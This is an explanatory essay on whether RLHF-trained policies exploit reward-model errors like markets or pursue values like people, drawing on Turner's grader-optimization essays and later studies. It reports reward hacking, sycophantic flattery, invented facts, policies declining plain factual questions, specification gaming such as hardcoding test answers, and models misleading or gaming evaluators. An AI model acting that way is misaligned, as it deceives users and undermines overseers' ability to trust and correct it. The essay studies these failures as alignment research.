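# Whether an AI policy trained against a reward model resembles a market or a person

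## The two comparisons and the training they describe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially chat assistants, to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgments, and a training algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and it makes mistakes. Researchers disagree about what happens to those mistakes when another model is trained to score highly, and their disagreement suggests two comparisons. The training may be like a market, where industries end up exploiting their customers' weak spots, or the trained model may be like a person, who wants things, plans for them, and gains nothing from self-deception.

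For example, an assistant might be trained against a reward model that slightly overrates flattery. A user sends it a business plan with an arithmetic mistake in the revenue forecast and mentions that the plan is nearly ready for investors. Most of the score depends on what the developers intended to reward, such as catching the mistake, but praise earns a little extra whether or not the plan deserves it. If the market comparison is right, praise should gradually increase during training, much as sugar creeps into breakfast cereal, without anyone having to want it. Under the person comparison, the outcome depends on what the assistant has come to want. An assistant that wants the plan to succeed will point out the mistake and has no reason to add phrases that only exploit the reward model's errors.

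Biases of this kind are common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user leans toward a wrong answer. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The reward models therefore favored the correction more often than not, but a policy trained against them could still exploit the many exceptions.

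### How the training works

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible answers and samples one. By the time RLHF begins, it has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers written by people.

The reward model comes from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma; the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The preferred answer is better informed and also more careful in tone, and a single comparison cannot show which of the two won the rater over. With enough comparisons the reward model should sort this out, but only as far as the data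 allow. The standard way to fit it assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. If flattery adds 0.2 to an answer's score, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers about 55% of the time, a bias that a developer could easily overlook.

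Training proceeds in rounds. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and an optimizer (the program that changes the policy's internal weights) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Stanford's lecture slides *Actor Critic Methods* describe the update in nearly those words. The changed policy then writes answers to the next batch. According to a textbook from Manning, such training usually runs for thousands or millions of batches. Even a modest experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, required scoring about 307,000 answers per run (600 rounds of 64 prompts, with eight answers to each).

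In one round of training on the business plan example, the policy writes eight answers, and two of them happen to open with a compliment. If those two are otherwise as good as the other six, they score 0.2 higher, and the update makes compliments slightly more likely next time. The policy doesn't need any information about the score for this to happen. In the ordinary setup, the score never appears in the text the policy reads, and training uses it to adjust the weights after the answer is complete.

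Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues explain, a policy without this restraint may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model when it should be improving. The penalty is blunt, though. It charges for distance in any direction, so an honest improvement costs as much as an equally large shift toward flattery. It can also be cheap. With $\tau$ at 0.05, an answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as its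 starting model did incurs a charge of about 0.12, which is less than the flattery bonus.

Many RLHF systems also contain a learned critic, which is often confused with the reward model. The reward model scores the finished answer and so determines what counts as success in training. The critic estimates, from the prompt and the answer so far, how much reward is still to come. The optimizer uses that estimate to tell whether a score was better or worse than expected, which makes the updates less noisy. A bad estimate can slow or distort learning, but it does not change which answers the reward model scores highly. Some authors define "critic" more narrowly. Sigaud's *Being Actor-Critic* reserves the word for estimates that learn from their own later estimates, which excludes a forecast used only as a baseline.

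A critic is also optional. PPO, which Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes as the usual choice for RLHF, has one. Newer methods such as GRPO and RLOO instead compare several answers to the same prompt, as the Manning textbook notes. Wang and colleagues used RLOO, so their policies could not have exploited a critic. Wolfe also describes training in which a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer, replaces the learned reward model. Here, "evaluator" means anything that does the judging, whether a reward model, a critic, a test script or a person.

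An adversarial input is one that gets a high score because of an error in the evaluator, whether or not anyone designed it to. For example, if three sentences of warm praise that leave the revenue mistake uncorrected outscore a plain correction, they are an adversarial input, even if the policy produced them by chance.

### The market and the person

In a market, companies try many variants of a product, and customers' choices decide which survive. When customers misjudge what is good for them, the variants that benefit from the mistake sell better and crowd out the others. This can happen even when a product's designer sincerely wants to make something people will enjoy. RLHF has the same structure. The policy's sampled answers correspond to the variants, the reward model's scores to purchases, and a rise in an answer's probability to a variant's survival.

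Wang and colleagues worked out the closest version of the market comparison, but with the reward model as a regulator instead of a customer. They treat the policy as a firm that collects "rent", meaning reward that true quality does not back. They measured true quality with two stronger reward models. The regulator role fits better in one respect, because customers are worse off when they buy badly, while a reward model's scoring errors harm the eventual users.

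Their experiments also make the prediction more precise. They trained policies against two reward models of equal accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One overrated confident detail, and the policies trained against it invented particulars about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. The other overrated the appearance of diligence, and its policies left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. But agreement with a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, because both reward models scored answers that agreed about the same as answers that resisted. The market comparison therefore predicts that a fault will grow only if the evaluator scores the faulty answer higher, not merely if it fails to detect the fault. The flattery case meets that condition by construction.

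Changing what earns reward should change what the policy exploits, and older evidence suggests it does. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) included a control in which models earned reward only for correct answers. Human evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less in this control than under the imperfect reward.

The person comparison starts from an agent that already has aims. Someone choosing a surgeon for a parent, for example, grades the candidates by their own judgment because they want the parent to recover. Errors in that judgment could harm the parent's chances, since a surgeon who only seems excellent doesn't help. A person who suspects that charm is swaying them will therefore ask for a second opinion. Someone who wanted only to feel certain would welcome being swayed and be satisfied with the most charming surgeon. Alex Turner, an alignment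 researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this argument about AI systems in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). Like the person who wants their parent to recover, a value-driven agent pursues things in the world rather than high ratings of its plans.

The two comparisons concern different evaluators. In the market comparison, the policy exploits the reward model, which is separate from the policy and may no longer be in use once training ends. In the person comparison, the evaluator is the agent's own sense of which plans are good. An assistant could take great care not to fool itself about the business plan and still have a character shaped, over 600 rounds, by the reward model's mistakes.

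### What training does and what the policy is after

The question "does the policy exploit its evaluator?" combines two questions. The first is whether training, through repeated sampling, scoring and updating, finds the evaluator's errors and builds them into the policy. The second is what the finished policy is trying to do when it answers. Turner separates the two. According to a clarifying note in TurnTrout's account, the argument concerns what motivates a trained agent, not the use of a grading procedure to train one. In the discussion under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner told a reader that the critique was not aimed at actor/critic training, and that an evaluative model which guides a policy's updates did not look doomed. Turner also remarked there that major religions have presumably evolved to spread without anyone needing to choose this deliberately.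 Turner thereby concedes the main point of the market comparison, that selection can find human weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

The training can therefore resemble a market while the policy it produces resembles a person. Suppose the flattery bonus produces an assistant that values putting users in a good mood. The assistant has no concept of a reward model, but it plans as a person does, choosing its compliments carefully, noticing when one falls flat, and trying another approach. It isn't deceiving itself, and it doesn't think it is deceiving anyone else. Training has still exploited the reward model, and the user still goes into the investor meeting with the wrong revenue figure.

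A policy might also care only about its score and still behave impeccably, as long as the evaluator judges well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) starts from this problem. A model that seeks the evaluator's approval and a model that pursues what its developers intended act the same way wherever the evaluator rewards the intended behavior. Good behavior in training therefore doesn't show which kind a model is, and training can't correct one without also affecting the other. A rise in flattery is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from habit, a desire to please people, or a calculated attempt to get reward.

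### Four tests

It helps to decide what would support each comparison before examining the evidence. Of the four main tests, two concern the training process (where the search takes place, and whether the evaluator learns) and two concern the policy.

The search for high scores may happen entirely outside the policy. In best-of-N selection, a program draws N answers from a policy, scores them, and keeps the top one. The policy's weights never change, so its aims can't explain any change in the results as N grows. Shapira and colleagues used this method on the questions described earlier. Where the reward model favored agreement, increasing N produced more answers that endorsed the user's mistake, and where it favored correction, increasing N produced fewer. The market comparison describes exactly this kind of selection. But a policy could also do the search itself. A model that reasons before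 it answers might draft several openings and keep the one it expects a grader to like, and the market comparison would then leave out something important about the model.

Højmark and colleagues use the term "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model represents its grader internally and its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide what it does. They stress that a model can reliably earn high reward without such a representation, much as a person can flatter out of habit. Signs of a representation can appear in a model's written reasoning, its searches for hidden grading scripts, or its internal activations. But a model that represents its grader may not act on that representation, just as a teacher may know the school inspector's checklist by heart and teach the same lessons regardless.

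We therefore need to ask whether the policy's behavior changes when its beliefs about the evaluator change. Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on matched sets of invented documents that differ in what they imply the grader prefers. In one pair, the first copy learns that users want for-loops in their code and the grader wants list comprehensions (a more compact equivalent), and the second learns the reverse. If the copies then write different code, each following its own supposed grader, their beliefs about the grader are steering their behavior. The grader and users need to disagree because a helpful model might otherwise treat the grader's preferences as a clue to what users want. The researchers don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. Some models recognized the test anyway, and one reasoned that it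 should side with users because graders would reward that.

Applying the test to the flattering assistant would mean teaching one copy that graders reward praise and the other that graders penalize it. Flattery that comes from habit or from wanting users to be pleased should persist in both copies, while flattery aimed at the score should fade in the second. The test cannot show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A result in coding tasks also may not hold in ordinary chat, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

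The remaining test is whether the evaluator learns from being fooled. Shoppers can stop buying, and people who notice that charm misleads them can discount it. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't adjust, so an error it rewards in round 10 is still rewarded in round 600. Developers can correct the reward model during the run, but *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* warns that the policy may find new errors faster than a human overseer can correct them, or may learn to trick the overseer as well. The market comparison also leaves open which side learns. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern gives markets the opposite role, as the outer check that supplies a ground truth for other kinds of optimization.

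An intermediate approach leaves the reward model unchanged but checks some of its scores. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers, replacing the reward model's score with the better measure of quality and fining answers whose rent was too high. With the expected fine held constant, raising the share of audited answers from 2% to 20% improved the policy's win rate, as judged by independent models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than no audits. When the audits instead followed a predictable rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit.

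## The argument that an agent with its own values plans like a person

Audits and corrections protect an evaluator from a policy that gains by fooling it. In three essays from 2022, the first with Garrett Baker, Turner argued that designers should instead remove the incentive to fool the evaluator. An agent that wants what the ratings are meant to measure gains nothing from a false rating, so designers don't need an evaluator that a clever agent can't fool.

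### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Turner's running example is an AI whose designers want it to make many diamonds. In one common design, an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The designers need an accurate grader, and they need the actor to want high grades. Turner objects that even if the design works as intended, the actor cares about the grader's estimates rather than about diamonds. A plan that tricks the grader into reporting an absurdly large number therefore serves the actor better than a plan that makes many diamonds. Turner calls this grader-optimization.

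Some readers took this as an attack on any agent that rates its options before choosing. In December 2022 Turner clarified that an actor is a grader-optimizer only if the grader's output is the main or only quantity it optimizes. Suppose a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. He has rated his plans, but his goal is a fun day. If his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun, he would be a grader-optimizer, and he could choose a plan that scrambled his sense of fun over any outing because he would rate it higher.

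The problem can arise without anyone tampering with a physical device. For example, a plan's grade could be the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. An actor has no access to Einstein, but it can still search for the plan he would rate highest, and he may rate that plan highly because of a gap in his judgment.

Turner illustrates the difference with a parable about a mother who can choose one of two motives for her son, who goofs off at school. Evaluation-child wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well, while value-child wants to work hard and behave well. While she is smarter than her son, either motive gets the homework done. Then evaluation-child notices her crush on his gym teacher. She would unknowingly rate a plan slightly higher if it kept him near the gym, so he studies a little less and spends a little more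 time there. As he gets smarter still, he works out how she arrives at her ratings. In Turner's deliberately silly example, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million, where honest work gets an 8 or a 9. Value-child could discover this too but would have no use for it, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

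Evaluation-child exploits another person's judgment, but an agent can also exploit its own. Turner imagines two versions of a man called Bill. The first finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone, and thinks about where they went and whether to call the police. The second wants only to believe that he owns real diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. The second Bill is a grader-optimizer, and his grader is his own sense of having succeeded.

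### Why a wider search finds worse errors

Turner ties the parable to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the errors average out to zero. The error of the top-scoring plan does not average out to zero, because a plan is more likely to come out on top if its error happens to be positive. For $n$ equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected error grows roughly as

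$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

It comes to about $0.85\sigma$ for three plans, $1.5\sigma$ for ten, $3.2\sigma$ for a thousand and $4.9\sigma$ for a million.

An agent could tolerate errors that grow so slowly, but Turner fears much rarer and larger ones, like the blackboard scribbles. Someone who compares three plans will almost never encounter such an error, but a search through every possible sequence of actions will encounter all of them, and a single rating of 10 million then decides the outcome. Turner thinks even a panel of thoughtful humans with 5,000 years to assess each plan wouldn't be safe, because some possible plan would impair their thinking and make them write down an enormous number.

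There is a standard statistical remedy, which is to distrust high scores. If true values also follow a normal distribution, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, then a plan that scores $s$ above average has an expected true value of only

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

above average. With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is error. But where every score is equally noisy, an agent that applies this discount picks the same plan as before and merely expects less from it. The remedy also needs correct figures for the spread of values and errors. Turner quotes the warning that a wide enough search will find whatever is wrong with those figures too.

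The curse therefore varies in severity. Turner describes choosing among three research directions while feeling grumpy about the second. He might pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. An idealized agent that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one is at the other extreme.

Turner doubts that making the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter will keep it secure. Checking a plan stops being easier than coming up with one when the planner is trying to exploit the checker's weaknesses. He put his confidence at about 95% that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and at about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These figures are his own judgment, not experimental results. He allows exceptions, such as a grader that awards one point for sitting in a particular chair and chewing gum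 in a particular way, and nothing for anything else. An actor can't fool this grader, but the grader can only produce a plan that its designer already had in mind.

Turner would object to grader-optimization even if the grader usually won. Under the non-adversarial principle, a rule of thumb from earlier alignment writing, designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to defeat it. In grader-optimization, the actor works to trick the grader while the designers work to harden the grader against the actor. Turner takes this conflict as a sign that the designers have given the actor the wrong motive.

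### How values can guide a search

His alternative relies on shard theory, an account of motivation that he developed with Quintin Pope. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that certain situations activate. Someone's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules. One makes the person reach for candy when it comes into view, another makes getting candy a goal when they are hungry, and another makes their mouth water at the word "candy". The person would still like candy without the last rule. But a search for the input that activates these rules most strongly would probably turn up something bizarre that isn't candy.

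Turner concludes that an agent's values need to work in the situations the agent actually gets into, which those values help determine. They don't need to evaluate every conceivable plan sensibly. He writes that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against." He also calls literally maximizing a value a type error, since a shard may not produce a number to maximize.

He illustrates this with a story about value-child's first day at school. Value-child's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he'll daydream about it in math class, which conflicts with his desire to work hard. So he asks a friend about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking. He compares options and prefers one at several points, but his aim is to learn some math, not to find a plan he would rate highly.

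An agent that can think about its own thinking has to decide which plans to consider. If it values diamonds, it might look for better ways to synthesize them. It might also explore plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which could convince it that the simulation itself yields countless diamonds. If the agent can foresee this, it predicts that the second search would lead to fewer real diamonds, and avoids it. It makes this prediction before the persuasive argument can impair its judgment. Turner compares the agent to a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will avoid going there.

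Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the essays with Turner, offered a more formal version. Suppose an agent has an evaluator meant to approximate some ideal standard, and the evaluator rates the plan "search widely for whatever this evaluator rates highest." A good evaluator takes into account that it makes mistakes and that such a search would find them, so it gives the plan a low rating. Turner doesn't think people need an ideal standard for this to work. They can reject a bad search based on their ordinary values, just as they can reject a bad purchase.

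A value-driven agent can still make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that he might, and claimed only that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes. Turner also accepts that one part of a mind can mislead another, for example by justifying a wish for a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy and help people. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to outgrow this. Wei Dai doubted that the human record supports so much optimism, and settling that question would take evidence about people.

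The argument also works equally well for bad values. An agent that wants paperclips has the same reason to avoid fooling itself about paperclips.

### What reward does to a policy

The argument so far assumes that the agent has values about the world. In a companion essay from the same year, Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy, so a policy that RLHF rewards for high scores does not necessarily want high scores. Reward changes a policy's weights so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations, and those computations need not have been about reward.

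His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward comes, the robot's network has just been processing trash and cans, so the training strengthens habits such as grabbing trash when it appears. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could now press the button itself, but this would mainly train it to press the button more, which its trash-collecting habits don't favor. If it can think ahead, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it wouldn't collect any trash if it pressed the button all day.

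Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, and policies that want reward should be good at getting it, but this doesn't show that a trained policy will want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about their genetic fitness. And if a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to touch red things, so selection alone doesn't tell us which of these the robot will end up with.

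Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without having it plan with an explicit model of the world. One commenter objected that any capable agent will plan with such a model, as people do when it matters. The commenter predicted that these agents will pursue reward even more than humans do unless their designers take great care. Another complained that Turner treated planning systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as minor exceptions. Turner guesses that the important factor is how much of its computation a system uses for search when it makes a decision.

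The premise has also weakened for language models. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner conceded that he had overlooked pretraining. His robot learns habits about trash before it learns what reward is. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. That text also describes clever AIs as chasing reward, and the model may act out the stereotype. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a model that tries to influence its reward signal and that, when choosing between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, picks the reward more than 70% of the time.

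The same update distinguishes wanting reward from specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task in a way nobody intended, such as by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner never denied that models would do this. A model can learn this trick because it worked, without caring about reward.

This is why his argument, which exempts the use of an evaluator in training, does not by itself answer the market comparison. We can adapt the parable to show how an evaluator's error becomes a value. Suppose the mother can't install motives in her son and has to praise him each evening instead, and her praise is slightly higher on days he spent near the gym. After a year he may like being at the gym without ever thinking about her ratings. He would then be a value-driven agent, but one of his values would have come from her mistake.

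Several steps of the argument hold regardless of how an agent was made. Picking the best-scored of many plans favors overrated ones. Wanting diamonds differs from wanting high estimates of diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid a line of thought if it foresees that the thought would mislead it about diamonds. Whether an agent wants diamonds, rather than high ratings or something that merely looked like diamonds during training, depends on how it was trained. In the original parable, the mother settles this by choosing the motive directly. Turner's point is that good behavior fits naturally into a description of an agent's values but not into a description of an agent that wants high ratings. He has said he isn't deriving good behavior from an assumption of good values. His point is a reason to train for good values rather than for a desire for high ratings, but it doesn't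 establish how often that training would succeed.

### Whether values are easier to get right than an evaluator

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, criticized this gap. Nearly every proposal he considers promising uses people as a source of information about what is good, and that information can get distorted before it shapes the AI's plans. An AI that wants high ratings may trick the evaluator, and one that developers try to give values may end up with different ones. Shah objected that Turner had described only the first danger, when choosing between the designs requires comparing both. As an example of the second, the mother might get an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work for its own sake, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

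Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. If two people were fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink ones and the other white, either would still produce diamonds after becoming vastly more intelligent. Likewise, an agent whose interest in diamonds is made up of many small rules keeps making them after losing one of those rules. But he thinks an AI that wants high estimates of diamonds would produce none.

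Shah agreed about the missing rule but was concerned about a different failure. Trainers might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the agent for it. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds at the time, and later find it filling the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that values do the optimizing, and Shah answered that this is why wrong values are dangerous. Turner's reply doesn't seem to me to answer the quartz example, because an agent devoted to quartz wants something other than diamonds, which is more than a small loss of interest in them.

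Another participant defended Turner by arguing that a design built on values needs fewer things to go right. In a design built on ratings, the actor has to base its decisions on the grader's output, and the grader has to be robust to everything the actor might propose. In a design built on values, the actor only has to base its decisions on diamonds. It then works to improve its own judgment about diamonds, so it helps the designers instead of working against them.

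Shah accepted this as evidence but suspected that both requirements come from the same difficulty, judging a model's plans correctly. To give an agent a value for diamonds, trainers must notice when they are rewarding something else, and trainers who can do that may also be able to build a good enough evaluator. He admitted that this inference was loose, because a judge that is right 80% of the time might be enough to instill a value, while an evaluator that an agent is trying to fool might have to be right more than 99% of the time. By the end, both agreed that the better design wasn't obvious, though Turner's defender still leaned toward values. Shah leaned toward ratings for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because an evaluator can leave that question open and an agent with fixed values can't.

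In a later exchange Turner guessed at how the two of them would rate the difficulties:

| Design | Giving the agent the intended motive | Getting good outcomes from that motive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants high ratings | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard |
| Agent with its own values | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard | Both: hard |

Shah's objection matters more for RLHF than the table suggests. The reward model is the evaluator that would instill the values, so it has to score behavior accurately during training. If the market comparison is right, that is also when its errors will cause harm.

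### Where the conflict goes

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, argued that Turner had made the conflict harder to see. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds as he understands them and builds an agent that values diamonds as the agent understands them. The agent then finds an unexpected way to make huge numbers of things that it counts as diamonds but he doesn't. The agent considers this a brilliant idea, while Byrnes sees it as exploiting a loophole. Without a separate grader, the conflict is between the agent and its programmer rather than between two parts of the system, and it's easy to forget that the programmer exists.

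Turner had answered a similar point by imagining a parent who likes lattes and a child who likes mochas. The child isn't searching for ways their tastes differ. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips would make plans that are terrible for people because it competes with them for the world, not because it hunts for flaws in anyone's judgment. This is a fair description of the agent's motive, but Byrnes still wouldn't get his diamonds.

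Byrnes also pointed out that human brains choose plans by rating them. He uses "valence" for the feeling that an idea is good or bad, and it is close to a tautology that people do what feels like a good idea. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* relies on the same picture of the brain. A lifetime of updates attaches positive or negative valence to everything a person thinks about. If an intervention gave the moon a high enough valence compared with friendship, justice and eating, the person's activities and plans would eventually center on the moon.

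The moon example supports Turner on one point, because the person's brain selects plans by their ratings, yet the person wants the moon and may never think about ratings. Byrnes himself distinguished this person from a hedonist, who thinks about what will produce good feelings and does it. Turner had no objection to an agent that merely selects plans by rating them. The December clarification followed a conversation in which the two found that much of their disagreement came from unclear writing.

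But the example also limits what we can conclude from comparing the agent with people. A person does have an internal evaluator, and its errors affect what the person wants. Someone whose brain has wrongly attached a high valence to the moon will find the moon very important, and won't experience this as a mistake to guard against.

### When an agent spells out its values

Another commenter thought shards describe most people most of the time, but not people at their most capable. In the commenter's example, a pandemic closes value-child's school and he goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island. She bakes him cakes and never disciplines him, he can hear the ocean, and he can put off the recorded lectures forever. The habits that got him away from a conversation about Fortnite don't help him here. To cope, he has to work out what those habits were for, adopt hard work as an explicit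 goal, and plan for it in a place he has never seen.

The commenter expects mature agents to do this with all their values and eventually combine them into a single utility function, a formula that ranks every outcome. Then the old problem returns, because the agent maximizes a formula that may not capture what the habits were good for. A kind person might sum up their kindness as a moral theory and do something monstrous by following it. An AI that had learned to keep humans around might decide that this habit really served a more abstract purpose that didn't require humans.

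Turner called the comment insightful and tentatively disagreed, without answering it in detail there. Elsewhere he addressed the related worry that a smarter agent considers more options and so brings back the optimizer's curse. He replied that an agent that cares about diamonds won't make itself smarter in a way it expects will delude it, since it would then get fewer diamonds. This answers part of the objection. On the island, value-child wants hard work and not a high rating for it, so an explicit goal hasn't turned him into evaluation-child. But that doesn't guarantee that he will sum up his values correctly, or notice if he doesn't. An agent might catch the error if it kept checking its formula against its older habits, but not if it had come to regard those habits as crude approximations of the formula.

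### The dispute over the planning code

Turner also sketched a value-driven planner in code. The agent starts with an empty plan, uses its model of the world to predict the plan's consequences, and has its diamond shard turn the prediction into a number. It then samples five changes to the plan, adopts one that raises the number, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. (As printed, the code predicts the consequences of the old plan where it should use the changed one, so it would never adopt anything. The discussion concerned what Turner evidently meant.)

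Shah was surprised, because this looked to him like an actor and a grader. The loop proposes changes and keeps those that the diamond shard rates higher. If that makes the agent a grader-optimizer, Turner had presented one that he thought could work. If it doesn't, Shah wanted to know what change would make it one. The code also fits poorly with Turner's remark that a shard may produce no number to maximize, since this shard produces one and the loop keeps changes that raise it.

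Turner compared the loop to ordinary neural network training, which reduces a measure of error step by step but doesn't pick at random from the best solutions. Similarly, his planner uses ratings to accept or reject changes without seeking the highest possible rating. He tried several definitions of a grader-optimizer and admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly what counts as one. Concretely, he said a grader-optimizer would have, in place of the diamond shard, a "diamond shard-shard" that responds to the predicted output of the agent's diamond grader.

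Shah then wrote out what each version computes. The value-driven planner rates a plan by $\hat D(\text{plan})$, the number of diamonds its world model predicts. The grader-optimizer rates it by $\hat G(\text{plan})$, the rating its world model predicts the diamond grader will give. The rest of the loop is the same. Both planners depend on some predictive model to detect deceptive plans, and a grader that accounted for how a plan might trick it could rate that plan lower.

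Turner answered that the rest of the loop would also differ, because the part that suggests changes has its own history of reinforcement. It would have learned to suggest plans such as studying how the grader works if the agent had earned reward for high grades, and plans about diamonds if the agent had earned reward for diamonds. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman likewise differ in which plans occur to them, as well as in how they rate the plans.

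That argument seems right, and it identifies a real difference between the two agents, but the value-driven agent is still subject to the optimizer's curse. After 200 rounds of five suggestions, the planner may have considered a thousand changes, and it will have favored those for which its world model overestimated the number of diamonds. Turner relies on reflection to protect against this, but the code has no separate step in which the agent checks whether its own prediction is trustworthy.

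Shah objected that Turner's case for value-driven agents described how they think but left out the reinforcement that made them think that way, even though the difference between the two planners now depended on that reinforcement. He still had no definition of "grader-optimizer" that included an agent that seeks human approval but excluded Turner's planner.

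## What markets do to consumers, and what people do to their own judgment

Turner relies on reflection to keep a value-driven agent from fooling itself, and people are his main evidence that this can work. The market comparison depends on the claim that sellers reliably find the weak spots in people's judgment. Economists, nutrition researchers and psychologists have tested versions of both claims, mostly without AI in mind.

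### Why competition finds buyers' weaknesses

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets produce manipulation as routinely as they produce useful goods. They define phishing as getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not the target, and they call the target a phool. Some phools lack information, while others let emotion override common sense or misread their situation because of a cognitive bias.

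Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the book grew out of a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman said that psychology treats people as machines prone to error, while economics is about equilibrium, in which someone takes any unclaimed profit. Akerlof and Shiller combined the two ideas. They compare business opportunities to checkout lines (retold in Fin24's *BOOK REVIEW*). Shoppers join the shortest line, so no line stays much shorter than the others. Investors look for unusual profits in the same way, and because a customer's mistake can be as profitable as a customer's need, someone will soon exploit any weakness that pays.

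Their first example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who hadn't planned to eat. Akerlof and Shiller write that if its founders hadn't thought of this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. The founders' motives therefore make little difference to the outcome, since a baker who loves sweet rolls and a cynic who has studied cravings could open the same shop. Competition also pushes reluctant sellers to take part. According to a critical review from the Independent Institute, Akerlof and Shiller claim that even businesspeople with integrity usually have to phish to survive. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic response to their book, gives the example of a phone company that sells people plans they don't need because its rivals would otherwise do so.

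Akerlof's account of the 2008 financial crisis is closer to RLHF, because it involves an evaluator. Credit rating agencies spent almost a century building a reputation for accuracy. Once finance became more competitive, an agency that gave a low rating could lose the client, so the agencies began to overrate mortgage securities while investors still trusted their ratings. RLHF lacks this pressure, because a reward model doesn't lose business when it gives a low score. Its errors come from its training data and its limited abilities.

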